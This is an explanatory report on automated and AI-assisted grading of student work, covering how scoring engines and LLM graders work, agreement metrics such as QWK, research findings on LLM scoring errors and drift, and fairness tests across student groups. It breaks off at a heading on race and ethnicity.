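# AI-assisted grading: wrong scores, bias and the work of correcting them

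## How automated grading works and how its accuracy is measured

Automated grading is the use of software to score work that students write in their own words, such as essays, short answers and explanations of how they solved a problem. A person scores this work against a rubric, the written criteria for each score, and the software has to give the score that person would give. Lottridge, Burkhardt and Boyer (2020), in *Digital Module 18*, a course for test specialists, define automated scoring as the use of algorithms that mimic human scoring. They say testing programmes increasingly use it because scores come back faster and cost less.

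Some automated scores are wrong. A harsh error gives a student a lower score than the work deserves, and a lenient error gives a higher one. Deciding what a piece of writing deserves is itself a matter of judgement, and most of the field's technical methods exist to deal with that.

### Two kinds of system

State exams use scoring engines, the older kind of grading software. A scoring engine learns from answers that people have already scored and predicts the score a person would give a new one. The newer kind, the LLM grader, is a large language model, such as the one behind ChatGPT, that takes in a rubric and an answer and returns a score.

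Texas has documented its scoring engine in unusual detail. Its state exam, STAAR, tests pupils from grade 3 (about age eight) into high school. According to the Texas Education Agency's *Scoring Process for STAAR Constructed Responses* (2023), students try out each new question in a field test well before exam day. From the results, educators pick "anchor" responses that clearly show what each score looks like, and write down why each one earned its score. Human scorers study the anchors, practise, and must pass a qualifying set before they score anything that counts. The engine is then trained on their scores.

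*Texas STAAR RLA Spring 2024 Administration*, the Texas Education Agency's technical report on its reading and writing tests, describes the next stage, which is statistical. The engine turns each response into numbers that represent its grammar, spelling, paragraphing, sentence variety and, to some extent, its meaning. Cambium Assessment, which runs the engine, uses 70 per cent of the human-scored responses to fit its models, 15 per cent to combine them and the last 15 per cent to test them. For essays, it builds one model to predict the first human reader's score and another to predict the second's. The engine combines the probabilities from both models and awards the total that it estimates the two readers would be most likely to give.

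The software can score an essay without understanding it. ETS, the American testing company that runs the GRE and TOEFL exams, says on its *e-rater Scoring Engine* page that the engine "doesn't have the ability to read" and that it applies weights to features that went with high or low human scores in the training essays. Each model is also specific to one question, so each new question needs its own human-scored sample. In 2024, Cambium refitted every Texas model on answers from the live exam a few days after testing closed, then scored everything again.

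A few scores come from fixed rules rather than prediction. In Texas, an essay gets a zero, without anyone reading it, if it has eight words or fewer or copies at least 80 per cent of its text from the passage or the question. In spring 2024 the first rule applied to 4.7 per cent of the 3.2 million essays and the second to 3.9 per cent.

An LLM grader needs no training sample. Tian, Liu and colleagues (2026), several of whom work for Colleague AI, a company with a grading product, describe one for schools in *Creating and Evaluating K-12 GenAI Assessment Graders Through Context Engineering*. Their software first assembles a bundle containing the question, the rubric, sample answers at different score points and grading instructions. It converts the student's work into text, using image recognition for handwriting, and sends it with the bundle to the language model. The model returns a score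 for each part of the task, with comments that justify the score and suggest improvements. The bundle stays the same for every student, so the whole class is graded on the same criteria. The sample answers matter most in mathematics, because language models generate text piece by piece from probabilities and make arithmetic mistakes, and a model that worked out its own answer key for every student might not produce the same key each time.

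Sometimes the model times out or returns a badly formatted response, so a paper gets no usable score. The teacher then has to find these papers and grade them by hand.

A teacher can do a rougher version of automated grading by pasting a rubric and an essay into a chatbot. Before an exam agency's engine can score anything, the agency must pay people to score a large sample of essays, which it also uses to measure how often the engine is wrong. A teacher with a chatbot can start at once but usually has no such sample to check the chatbot's scores against.

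Ellis Page argued in 1966 that computers could score essays, and his Project Essay Grade did so by measuring computable stand-ins for quality, which he called "proxes". The Intelligent Essay Assessor followed in 1997 and compared an essay's content with that of essays already scored. *Empirical Analysis of the Effect of Context* (2025) dates ETS's first commercial use of e-rater to February 1999. The program was first used to score essays on the GMAT, the entrance test for business schools. From about 2016 researchers turned to neural networks, which learn which features of a text to use. ChatGPT's release in late 2022 gave any teacher with an internet connection access to a kind of tool that only testing organisations could previously afford to build.

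### Agreement, severity and QWK

Researchers test both kinds of system by having the software score answers that people have already scored, then comparing the two sets of scores. The human score is called the reference score.

Exact agreement is the share of answers on which the two scores are identical. Adjacent agreement is the share on which they differ by no more than one point, though some reports, including the Texas one, use "adjacent" only for answers exactly one point apart. *Computer Analysis of Essay Content for Automated Score Prediction* (Burstein, Braden-Harder and colleagues, 1998) reported that an e-rater prototype came within a point of the human score on 95 per cent of one set of test essays. On a short scale, however, a grader can do well on this measure by giving every answer a middling score.

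Average severity is the software's mean score minus the mean reference score. A negative figure means the software is harsher than the human graders. To compare tests with different scales, researchers divide this difference by the standard deviation of the scores and call the result the standardised mean difference.

The measure that dominates the research is quadratic weighted kappa, or QWK. It corrects for agreement by chance and penalises large gaps more than small ones:

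QWK = 1 − (Σ wᵢⱼ Oᵢⱼ) / (Σ wᵢⱼ Eᵢⱼ), with wᵢⱼ = (i − j)² / (N − 1)²

Here i is the human score, j is the software's score and N is the number of possible scores. Oᵢⱼ is the share of answers that received that pair of scores. Eᵢⱼ is the share expected if the human and the software each gave every score as often as they actually did, but without regard to the answers. The weight wᵢⱼ is zero when the scores match and grows with the square of the gap, so a two-point gap counts four times as much as a one-point gap. A QWK of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

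Take ten invented essays on a scale from 0 to 4, scored by a person and by two automated graders.

| Essay | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference score | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 2.5 |
| Grader A | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 2.5 |
| Grader B | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 2.1 |

Graders A and B each match the person on six of the ten essays and miss the other four by a single point, so both have 60 per cent exact agreement and 100 per cent adjacent agreement. The average squared gap between the person's scores and the grader's is 4/10, or 0.4, for both. Pairing every reference score with every score the grader gave, regardless of essay, gives an average squared gap of 2.1 for both. The division by (N − 1)² cancels out, so QWK is 1 − 0.4/2.1, or 0.81, for each grader.

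But students would care which one graded them. Grader A's errors go both ways and cancel out over the class, while Grader B's are all harsh, so four students in ten lose a point. Only the severity figure, a standardised difference, shows this. It is 0 for A and about −0.4 for B. The same ten essays also show why QWK corrects for chance. Software that gave every essay a 3 would be within a point on eight of the ten, but its QWK would be 0.

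Testing companies look at several measures together. *Exploration of the Proportional Reduction in Mean-Squared Error for Evaluating Automated Scores* (Casabianca, McCaffrey and colleagues, 2023) lists the usual rules of thumb, which come from a 2012 paper by Williamson, Xi and Breyer. QWK should be at least 0.70, it should be less than 0.10 below the QWK between two human scorers, and the standardised mean difference should be under 0.15 in either direction. Grader B would easily pass the first rule but fail the third.

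QWK has other weaknesses. In *Evaluating Quadratic Weighted Kappa as the Standard Performance Metric*, Doewes, Kurdhi and Saxena compare two raters who score three essays 1, 2, 3 and 2, 1, 3. The QWK is 0.50. If both raters give the last essay a 4 instead of a 3, QWK rises to 0.78, although they disagree exactly as much as before. The paper recommends looking at the full table of both raters' scores. *Quadratic Weighted Kappa Is Not Enough for Evaluating Automated Essay Scoring Models*, by Albatarni and Elsayed, warns that small samples and lopsided score distributions can make QWK unstable or misleading. Casabianca and her co-authors at ETS prefer to measure how much better the software's score predicts the average score from many human raters than guessing the mean would. They found one test question with a QWK of 0.86 and almost no difference in severity that scored only 0.25 on this measure,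 where 1 is perfect.

### Why people are the yardstick

Essays have no answer key, so the closest thing to a correct score is the one trained people give, and they often disagree. When two human scorers read the same Texas essays in spring 2024, they gave identical scores between 59.6 and 73.5 per cent of the time, depending on the grade level and which of the rubric's two parts they were applying. One part has only four possible scores and the other has three. On the simplest short answers, worth one point, human scorers matched about 90 to 97 per cent of the time. Software that matched human scores exactly 70 per cent of the time would therefore be doing well on the essays but poorly on these short answers.

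Agencies ask whether the software agrees with a person about as often as a second person would. The Texas Education Agency requires this level of agreement as a condition of using its scoring engine. In *The black box of AI assessment*, Christodoulou and Wheadon (2026), who run the assessment company No More Marking, make the same comparison outside state exams. Their judges decide which of two pieces of children's writing is better. Two people pick the same piece about 85 per cent of the time, and the AI judges agree with the human judge 82 to 83 per cent of the time.

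Agreement between two human scorers is a fair standard for grading software, but a lower one than it looks. *Has Automated Essay Scoring Reached Sufficient Accuracy?* (Uto, 2026) treats each human score as a true score plus a random error from tiredness, carelessness or misunderstanding. When two people score the same essay, both errors reduce their agreement. Averaging their scores cancels much of the error, so good software can agree with the average more closely than the two people agree with each other. On one standard set of essays, the average quadratic weighted kappa (QWK) between human scorers is 0.754, which means that roughly 75 per cent of the variation in one person's scores reflects real differences between essays and 25 per cent is noise. Averaging two people's scores halves the noise, and the best possible QWK against that average is about 0.93. On a second set, written by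 learners of English, the QWK between human scorers is only 0.501 and the ceiling is about 0.82, so software that only matches human agreement there is still far below the ceiling.

Uto's calculation assumes that scorers' errors are independent. If the scorers all undervalue the same kind of writing, averaging their scores does not remove the error, and software trained on those scores will learn it.

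When human and AI judges disagree, the AI is not always wrong. Christodoulou reviews the big disagreements after every assessment, and reports that most come from the human judges pressing the wrong button or being misled by bad handwriting.

### Grading for learning and grading for the record

How much a wrong score matters depends on what the score is used for. Formative grading gives students feedback while they can still improve the work. Summative grading produces a score that counts towards a course grade or an exam result.

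*Implementation Considerations for Automated AI Grading of Student Work* (Tian, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a seven-week pilot in Washington State in which 19 teachers used an LLM grader with their own classes. For each assignment, a teacher could let students see the AI's comments and resubmit, or allow only one submission. Teachers liked the comments but distrusted the scores. One reported that the tool had scored some students out of 20 and others out of 10 on a ten-point assignment. As a reason to keep comments and grades apart, the paper also cites a 1986 experiment by Butler and Nisan, in which sixth-graders who received only comments did better and were more motivated than those who also received grades.

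Testing organisations make a similar distinction. ETS uses its e-rater engine in practice tests, but for the GRE and TOEFL it combines the engine's scores with human ratings. Massachusetts varies the amount of human scoring by grade, according to the state education department's page *Scoring Student Answers to Constructed-Response Questions and Essays*. In grade 10, a person and the engine each score every essay. In grades 3 to 8, the engine scores the essays first and people then check its scores on 10 per cent of them.

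### What can happen to a wrong score

A teacher may catch a wrong score before the student sees it, but checking takes time. She has to read the answer, compare it with the rubric and change the score, and often the comments too. A mathematics teacher in the Washington pilot said the tool saved time only if its comments matched what he or she would have written: "Otherwise I have to re-do it anyway." In a state exam, only the agency's hired scorers can catch an error before release, and they see only the answers that the agency sends them. The engine alone scored 72.2 per cent of the 9.69 million responses in the Texas Education Agency's spring 2024 tests, so nobody could have caught an error in about seven million of them before release.

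Someone can also contest a score afterwards. Students in the Washington pilot who had received warm comments and a low score asked their English teacher whether the grade was right, and the teacher had to work out the answer. On a state exam, contesting a score means requesting a rescore after results are out. In Texas, a parent or someone in the school district first has to suspect that something is wrong. District testing staff then have to file the request within a set window, since parents cannot file it themselves, and a human scorer reads the response again. There is a fee, which the state waives only if the score changes.

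A wrong score that nobody corrects is a residual error. The student is left with it, and teachers and parents who see it base their plans on it.

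## How often AI graders get scores wrong, and in what way

Error rates for LLM graders vary widely. In studies published in 2026, they agreed with a lecturer on almost every multiple-choice answer in one exam, but put psychology essays in the same degree class as human examiners only about half the time. The kind of error matters as much as the number of errors, because a teacher can correct some kinds for the whole class at once but has to look for others paper by paper.

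### How far off the scores are

The psychology result comes from OpRaise's *AI in University Assessment*, which a Cambridge-led team published in May 2026. The team collected 761 essays from 125 student volunteers at Cambridge, Nottingham and Manchester Metropolitan. Examiners had already scored the essays from 0 to 100, and the team had Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash score them too. It tried 27 versions of the instructions on a fifth of the essays, kept the best version for each model, and averaged the three models' scores, giving more weight to the more accurate models. The reported results cover all 761 essays, including the fifth used to choose the instructions, so they may overstate the models' accuracy.

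British universities sort degree work into classes, from a first (70 and above) down to a fail. The combined score fell in the same class the examiners gave for 63 per cent of the Cambridge essays, 53 per cent at Nottingham and 35 per cent at Manchester Metropolitan. Manchester Metropolitan supplied 456 of the 761 essays, so the overall rate is about 44 per cent, a little under the "around half" reported in the University of Cambridge's press summary, *AI not yet good enough to mark university essays* (2026).

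A class match is a crude measure, because marks of 69 and 71 for the same essay count as a miss, while marks of 60 and 69 count as a match. But the other measures look no better. The average gap was 5.2 points at Cambridge and Nottingham and 8.3 at Manchester. QWK was 0.61 at Cambridge, 0.42 at Nottingham and 0.33 at Manchester, all below the usual 0.70 threshold, though two human markers often miss that threshold on essays too. The Cambridge team judged the agreement there close to what two people would reach.

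Kay, Rutherford and colleagues (2026), in *Can GenAI be trained to mimic human markers of extended written assignments*, had two versions of ChatGPT, GPT-4o and GPT-5.1 Instant, grade 50 first-year bioscience essays under four set-ups. They chose the essays to cover a wide range of scores. The human average was 66.1. Seven of the eight combinations of model and set-up gave a higher average, by as much as 7.3 points, although one of those seven differences was small enough to be chance. AI scores for individual essays ranged from 24 points below the human score to 21 points above it.

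Older models did better on some school essays. Karjus, Allkivi and colleagues (2026), in *Machine-Assisted Grading of Nationwide School-Leaving Essay Exams with LLMs and Statistical NLP*, tested five models from April 2025 or earlier on 1,545 essays from Estonia's 2024 trial exams. Two assessors had scored each essay on nine criteria, for a maximum of 27 points. In grade 9, GPT-4o missed the average of the two assessors by 2.66 points, and on some criteria, such as vocabulary, the models differed from that average about as much as a single assessor did. The results were worse in grade 12, where GPT-4.1 missed the average by 4.97 points and nearly always scored too high.

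Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating AI Grading on Real-World Handwritten College Mathematics*, ran GPT-4.1-mini, a small model from 2025, on handwritten calculus quizzes by nearly 800 students at the University of California, Irvine. Over 3,945 answers, its scores averaged 0.40 points lower than the teaching assistants' scores. Depending on the quiz, 68 to 86 per cent of its scores were within one point of theirs, which is a wide margin because sample questions in the paper carry only 3 or 4 points. Reviewers checked 3,851 of the model's evaluations and judged 80 per cent fully correct, 10 per cent acceptable and 11 per cent wrong.

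Newer models still grade mathematics inaccurately. Sapkota and Murshed (2026), in *LLMs as Teaching Assistants for Mathematics Exam Grading*, tested six models, including ChatGPT 5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7, on 28 undergraduate exams in discrete mathematics. The best set-up's totals differed from the human totals by 8 points on average, and the human totals spanned about 30 points. No set-up exactly matched the human score on more than 22 per cent of answers.

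The closest match comes from AlGhamdi (2026), a lecturer in Saudi Arabia. *Reliability of Claude Code as an Agentic AI Grading System* describes using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, which can open files and carry out a long job by itself, to grade a computer graphics exam that students had answered by hand in a mix of Arabic and English. On 20 papers, the totals from Claude Opus 4.6 correlated at 0.97 with the lecturer's and differed from them by an average of 0.85 points out of 20. Agreement was nearly perfect on multiple choice (a quadratic weighted kappa of 0.98) and much lower on everything else (0.65 to 0.74).

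| Study | Work scored | Models | Gap from the human score |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpRaise | 761 psychology essays | Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash, combined | 5.2 to 8.3 points out of 100 |
| Kay and colleagues | 50 bioscience essays | GPT-4o, GPT-5.1 Instant | Average score 3.6 points lower to 7.3 higher, out of 100 |
| Karjus and colleagues | 1,545 Estonian school essays | Five models from 2024 and early 2025 | 2.7 to 5.0 points out of 27 |
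| Yu and colleagues | 3,945 handwritten calculus answers | GPT-4.1-mini | 0.5 to 1.1 points per question |
| Sapkota and Murshed | 28 discrete mathematics exams | Six models from 2026 | 8.0 to 18.4 points on the exam total |
| AlGhamdi | 20 handwritten graphics exams | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.85 points out of 20 |

How serious these gaps are depends on the spread of the scores. Most of the bioscience students score between 52 and 75, so a five-point error is about a fifth of that range.

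### Scores that are all too high or all too low

If a grader is too harsh or too lenient by the same amount for everyone, the error is easy to correct. A teacher can score a sample by hand, work out the average gap, and add or subtract it for the whole class. GPT-4.1 comes close to this case on the grade 12 essays in Estonia. Its scores were 4.68 points too high on average, and its average error, counting scores that were too high or too low, was only slightly larger at 4.97 points. Subtracting 4.68 points from every essay would correct the class average and should make the typical error much smaller.

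The o4-mini model on grade 9 is the opposite case. Its average score was exactly right, but its individual scores were off by an average of 2.68 points. There is no constant offset to subtract, and a teacher who compared only the class averages would find no error.

The correction also has to come from the same exam. GPT-4.1 was 1.71 points too generous in grade 9 and 4.68 in grade 12, although the rubrics had almost the same structure. Karjus and colleagues tried stricter instructions for grade 12, but the error fell only to 4.27. Models can also err in opposite directions. Gemini 1.5 Pro was 3.66 points too harsh on the same grade 9 essays. AlGhamdi lists earlier studies that found language models more generous than people and others that found them harsher, including one of the latter on 4,315 essays.

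Sometimes the grading instructions matter a lot. Sapkota and Murshed first told their six models to require explicit evidence and complete justification, and the models took off too many points for partly correct reasoning. Telling them to credit valid ideas despite imperfect notation reduced every model's average error. Gemini 3.1 Pro's fell from 12.66 points to 8.00.

Claude Code's scores on the Saudi exam were 0.68 points too high on average. Subtracting that from every score would leave about 95 per cent of papers within 1.3 points of the lecturer's total. With grade boundaries at 10, 14 and 17 out of 20, an error of that size can still change a student's grade.

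### Scores squeezed towards the middle

LLM graders tend to score weak work too high and strong work too low. Every model in the OpRaise test did this. On average, the models gave several points less than examiners to an essay the examiners had scored 75, and several points more to one they had scored 50. The team also measured how much of the spread in the human scores the models preserved, with 1.0 meaning all of it. The values ranged from 0.47 for Gemini 3 Flash at Cambridge to 0.82 for Claude at Nottingham.

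The bioscience essays are a more extreme case. From the pattern in their data, Kay and colleagues predict that ChatGPT would give about 66 to an essay that a human scored 50, a borderline lower second, and about 67 to an essay that a human scored 80, a strong first.

Part of this squeeze comes from luck in the human scores. A second human marker would also, on average, give less than 80 to essays that a first marker had scored 80. If luck accounted for a quarter of the variation in the bioscience scores, as Uto estimated for one standard set of essays, a second person would average about 77 on the essays first scored 80 and about 54 on those first scored 50. ChatGPT's 67 and 66 are far from those averages.

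Neither better instructions nor calibration with human scores has stopped AI graders from squeezing scores into too narrow a range. The OpRaise team told the models what spread of scores to expect and, in some versions, explicitly told them to correct for the bias. Kay and colleagues calibrated the software with human scores and, in one set-up, human comments as well. Averaging several models does not help either, because they all err in the same direction.

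Stretching the scores back out with a formula works only if the software has put the students in the right order. On a scale where 1 means the same order, OpRaise's combined score reached 0.65 at Cambridge and 0.36 at Manchester Metropolitan, so stretching would push some students further from the score they deserve. Yeadon, Hardy and colleagues (2026), physicists at Durham, warn that a marking system can match the spread of human marks and still fail to order answers by quality. In Sapkota and Murshed's study, the lenient instructions brought Gemini 3.1 Pro's totals closer to the human ones, but the correlation between the two fell from 0.58 to 0.34.

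This error is hard to check for because the papers that most need a second look get ordinary scores. An outstanding essay given a 66, for example, looks like any other essay with that score. The class average looks normal too, because the points that strong students lose offset the points that weak students gain.

### Style, keywords and familiar steps

In the OpRaise data, the models gave higher scores to longer essays, and to essays with more complex sentences, a wider vocabulary and more linking words. Human scores had almost no relationship with any of these. The effects were small, and the strongest, for range of vocabulary, was small to medium. The Cambridge press summary's phrase "style over substance" suggests a larger effect. Even a small one may matter for fairness, because some groups of students write in the favoured style more than others.

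Claude also gave some short answers on the Saudi exam too much credit. One question was about how greyscale values in an image file relate to the properties of a material. Claude gave credit to some students who used the right words, such as "smooth" and "rough", without explaining the mechanism. AlGhamdi overrode five of these scores across three papers. Two other questions were about a friend's misleading advice on refresh rates. Claude tended to give points for correct definitions that didn't address the advice, and its agreement with the lecturer fell to a QWK of 0.26 on one question and 0.15 on the other.

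Yu and colleagues found that GPT-4.1-mini, when grading mathematics, was too lenient with answers that followed the expected steps but contained wrong reasoning, and too harsh with valid methods that the rubric did not mention. To reduce the harshness, they scored each answer with both a strict checklist and a looser rubric, and kept the higher score. This brought the scores closer to the teaching assistants' than either rubric did alone. However, the model was harsh to begin with, and keeping the higher score can only raise scores, so some of the gain may come from added generosity rather than better judgement of unusual methods.

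A wrong score of this kind is hard to spot on a quick read because the answer looks good. To catch it, the teacher has to follow the argument, which is most of the work of grading the answer from scratch.

### Different scores for the same answer

Language models can give different outputs for identical input, so the same essay could get a different score if graded again. When OpRaise rescored 100 essays over five days, Gemini 3 Flash gave identical scores 99 per cent of the time, Claude 98 per cent and GPT-5.4 84 per cent. When Claude Code regraded 15 of the Saudi papers a week later, the largest change in a total was 2 points out of 20 and no student's grade changed.

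Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Impacts of Histories and Models on LLM Grading*, got much less stable results from other models. They ran Grok-4.1-Fast and GPT-oss-120b three times each over 180 reading reports by graduate students in software engineering. The scores changed between runs even with the models' randomness set to zero. On a measure where 1 means that two runs rank the students identically, Grok's least consistent pair of runs scored 0.67, and the GPT model's results were below 0.50, which the researchers class as poor.

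They also checked whether the models could find weak work. Teaching assistants had given 29 of the reports a B or lower. The bottom fifth of each run's ranking included seven to nine of these, while a random fifth would have included about six. Only one assistant had graded each report, so the human grades may explain some of the mismatch, but a teacher could not use rankings like these to find struggling students.

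An AI grader can be consistent and still be wrong. Brookes, in *Marking the Markers*, compared GPT-5 with three human markers on ten creative writing essays and found the AI 5.6 times more consistent once it had seen examples, though ten essays is a very small sample. In the OpRaise test, Gemini 3 Flash gave almost identical scores when it graded the same work again, but it also compressed the Cambridge scores into a narrower range than any other system did. Running the software twice will reveal a score that varies, but not one that is wrong in the same way both times.

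Agreement between different models is only weak evidence that their scores are right. The three OpRaise models agreed with each other far better (a QWK above 0.74 for every pair) than their combined score agreed with the examiners, which suggests that they share some of their mistakes.

### Drift over a long session

When a teacher pastes thirty essays into one chat, the earlier essays and scores can affect the later ones. Zhou and colleagues tested this with Grok on 50 of the reports. The scores Grok gave in one continuous session differed clearly from those it gave when it graded each report on its own. Reversing the alphabetical order of the files hardly changed the overall level of the scores, but the rankings from the two orders agreed only moderately (0.53), so a student's rank depended partly on the file's name.

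ChatGPT's scores also shifted in the bioscience study. GPT-5.1 Instant scored 3.6 points below the human average when it had only the rubric and one essay, but 7.3 points above when it graded the same essays with the same rubric one after another in a single chat. Its scores were also bunched more closely together in the single chat. Kay and colleagues suspect that the scores crept upwards as the chat went on, but they did not check whether later essays scored higher.

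A teacher can prevent most of this shift by opening a new session for each paper. Correcting it afterwards is harder, because a teacher can't tell from the finished scores how far each one moved. Regrading each paper in its own session is probably quicker than working out the shift.

### Misread handwriting and drawings

The calculus software used GPT-4.1-mini to turn the handwriting into typed mathematics and then grade the typed version, so any misreading carried through to the score. Reviewers found problems in 12 per cent of the transcriptions. Fractions inside fractions caused most of the trouble when students wrote them close together. The software also had difficulty with heavy crossing-out, and it sometimes misread the final-answer box even when it had read the working correctly.

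Some misreadings helped the student. When an answer box was blank, the model occasionally wrote its own full solution, until Yu and colleagues changed the instructions and printed "Solution" and "Final Answer" inside the boxes. In under 2 per cent of cases, it corrected a student's mistake while copying the answer.

Claude Opus 4.6, a newer and much stronger model, still sometimes misread students' corrections. When one student in the Saudi exam circled the right option, crossed it out and circled a wrong one, Claude gave the point for the crossed-out answer. It read the same kind of correction properly on another question in the same paper. Claude did worse on drawings, matching the lecturer's score exactly on 11 of 20, and a week later it repeated its own score on only 5 of 15. It gave full credit for one faulty drawing, apparently because of a note the student had written beside it.

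The comments don't help much in finding these errors, because they describe the software's reading of the page. Claude correctly explained the deduction for only three of the 11 drawings that lost points. A teacher needs to see the original page next to the score. The teacher can then spot a misread circle in seconds, but has no indication of which pages to check.

### When the human score is wrong

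All these error figures are rates of disagreement with a human grader, who can also be wrong. Estonia's official grade 12 exam gives some idea of how often. Two experts score each essay, and a third steps in when their scores differ by more than 30 per cent. That happened for 5.5 per cent of essays in 2023 and 8.5 per cent in 2024. Of the 96 students who appealed in 2024, 60 per cent got a higher score. Students appeal when they have reason to suspect an error, so that rate can't be applied to the typical essay, but it does show that wrong scores get through even with two experts and a checking rule.

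AlGhamdi went back and looked. Before seeing any of Claude's scores, the lecturer had graded the 20 papers, which came to 440 separate scores. The two graders differed by at least half a point on 116 of them. The lecturer reread those answers against the marking scheme and changed 18 scores, seven of Claude's and eleven of the lecturer's own. (The paper's section on limitations gives a different count, with six human changes.)

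The review does not establish that Claude was the better grader. The lecturer raised eight of the eleven human scores to match Claude's after seeing Claude's score. These changes may have corrected harsh grading, but they may also include some deference to Claude, and no one else judged the scores. The review also covered only disagreements, so it would have missed any mistake that both graders made.

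The lecturer left 98 of the 116 disagreements as they were, because the review did not show that either score was an error. Most were matters of partial credit, where two reasonable people could differ by half a point. The seven overturned scores are 1.6 per cent of everything Claude graded. That figure is closer to what most people mean by a "wrong score" than the 26 per cent on which the two graders disagreed, but it is a minimum, for the reasons above.

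The review also made the published results look better. AlGhamdi calculated all of them, including the 0.97 correlation, after the lecturer's changes, most of which removed a disagreement. On 15 other papers, where the lecturer changed nothing, Claude was 1.18 points too generous in its first run, compared with 0.68 on the reviewed papers. The review may explain only part of this difference, because the papers were not the same. Figures from before such a review are a better guide to how far the software will be from a teacher's own first scores, and they will usually be worse.

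Whether an AI grader seems too harsh also depends on which human scores are treated as correct. On the calculus quizzes, GPT-4.1-mini was 0.40 points harsher than the teaching assistants, but its differences from the reviewers' scores were centred on zero. The reviewers used the AI's own rubric and judged its output, which may have pulled their scores towards the AI's. The assistants used a different rubric and were sometimes lenient.

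More human scores per answer would help. Kay and colleagues, who had one marker per essay, suggest that a consensus score would be a better reference. Karjus and colleagues had two assessors and measured how often the AI total fell between the lowest and highest plausible human totals. For the two best models in grade 9, this happened 67 and 68 per cent of the time. The lowest total was the sum of the lower score on each criterion and the highest was the sum of the higher score, so the range can be wider than the gap between the two assessors' actual totals, which makes the test generous to the AI.

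### Why the studies disagree

Agreement depends a good deal on the type of question. In the Saudi exam, it ranged from nearly perfect on multiple choice to a QWK of 0.65 on questions that required students to weigh competing arguments. Multiple choice made up a quarter of the exam's points, which raises the agreement on totals. Errors can also cancel out when many small scores are added up. In the bioscience study, the overall scores looked reasonable, but scores on individual criteria were off by as much as 40 points. Anyone who gives students a score for each criterion can expect more errors than the totals suggest.

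AlGhamdi wrote the exam, the marking scheme and the instructions for Claude, and also gave the reference scores. The OpRaise essays came from 87 assignments in 50 modules at three universities. I expect software that has a careful lecturer's own detailed answer key to match that lecturer more easily than it can match the habits of many examiners, and this is probably a large part of the gap between 0.97 and the OpRaise results. Vague rubrics also make it harder for software to match human scores. Kay and colleagues suspect that grade descriptions such as "good", "excellent" and "outstanding" contribute to the squeeze, because experienced markers have their own sense of the difference and the software does not.

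Correlation and QWK also depend on the range of scores. They rise when a class contains both very weak and very strong students, who are easy to tell apart, and fall when students' scores are close together. Kay and colleagues chose their 50 essays for a wide range, which is fairer to the software on ranking but makes it easier to see when the software squeezes scores into a narrower range. Language seems to matter less than one might expect. Older models coped with Estonian, which has only about 900,000 native speakers, and Claude produced the closest match of all on a mix of handwritten Arabic and English.

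A better model should grade more accurately, but it is hard to say by how much, because no two of these studies tested different generations of model on the same work under the same conditions. The nearest comparison is in the bioscience study, where GPT-5.1 Instant's scores were no closer to the human scores than GPT-4o's. Both are chat models from 2025 or earlier, and stronger ones have been released since.

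The safest course for a school or university, and the one OpRaise recommends, is to test the exact system against the institution's own markers on its own assignments before using it, and to keep testing afterwards. Test results soon go out of date. Kay and colleagues started with the current version of ChatGPT, and OpenAI released a new one before they finished the analysis.

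## Which students receive the wrong scores

A grader can be accurate for a school as a whole and still be unfair to some of its students. Suppose that software scores the work of 1,000 students, 900 from a majority group and 100 from a minority group, and gets 10 per cent of the majority's scores wrong and 30 per cent of the minority's. The majority receives 90 wrong scores and the minority 30, so the overall error rate is 12 per cent, close to the majority's rate because most students are in that group. But a minority student is three times as likely to get a wrong score, and the minority receives a quarter of the wrong scores although it is a tenth of the school.

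Overall accuracy can improve while the gap between the groups' error rates grows. If an update cut the error rate to 8 per cent among 900 majority students and raised it to 40 per cent among 100 minority students, there would be 112 wrong scores (72 plus 40), and the overall error rate would fall to 11.2 per cent.

If the minority's 30 wrong scores are all too low, the group's average drops. But if some are too low and others too high, the errors can cancel out in the group's average, just as they can in a class's.

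### Three fairness tests, and how they disagree

*The many dimensions of algorithmic fairness in educational applications*, by Loukina, Madnani and Zechner, discusses several definitions of fairness. Later studies have turned such definitions into measurements, three of which are common.

The average-difference test compares groups by the software's mean score minus the human mean. If the difference is −0.4 for one group and −0.1 for another, the software marks the first group down by an extra 0.3 points on average. The error-rate test compares how often the software is wrong in each group, or how large its errors are, whether too high or too low. The equal-score test compares only students with the same human score. If essays that people scored 3 get an average of 3.1 from the software in one group and 2.8 in another, the software is scoring similar work differently.

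Debelak and Ziegler (2026), in *Testing standards for AI-based scores in automated essay scoring*, ask for both similar accuracy in every group and an average difference near zero. A grader can pass two of the three tests and fail the third.

LLM graders tend to push scores towards the middle. In an invented example, a grader using a scale from 1 to 5 gives a 4 to every essay that deserves a 5 and a 2 to every essay that deserves a 1, and it gets the 3s right. It grades two groups of 100 students, and Group A has the stronger writers.

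| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Human scores | 60 essays at 5, 40 at 3 | 40 essays at 3, 60 at 1 |
| Average human score | 4.2 | 1.8 |
| Average software score | 3.6 | 2.4 |
| Average difference | −0.6 | +0.6 |
| Error rate | 60% | 60% |

The two groups have the same error rate, and students with the same human score always get the same software score, so the software passes both of those tests. On the average-difference test, the groups are 1.2 points apart. The software doesn't use students' group in scoring, but 60 students in Group A lose a point and 60 in Group B gain one. If the scores decide university places, students in Group A have good reason to complain.

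The equal-score test can also indicate bias where there is none, because human scores are partly luck. Suppose that luck accounts for a quarter of the variation, as in Uto's estimate, and that one group averages 4 and another 3. Among essays that a person scored 3.5, those from the stronger group are more often good essays with an unlucky score, while those from the weaker group are more often modest essays with a lucky one. On average they deserve about 3.63 and 3.38, so even a perfect grader would show a gap of a quarter of a point.

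### Race and ethnicity in school essays

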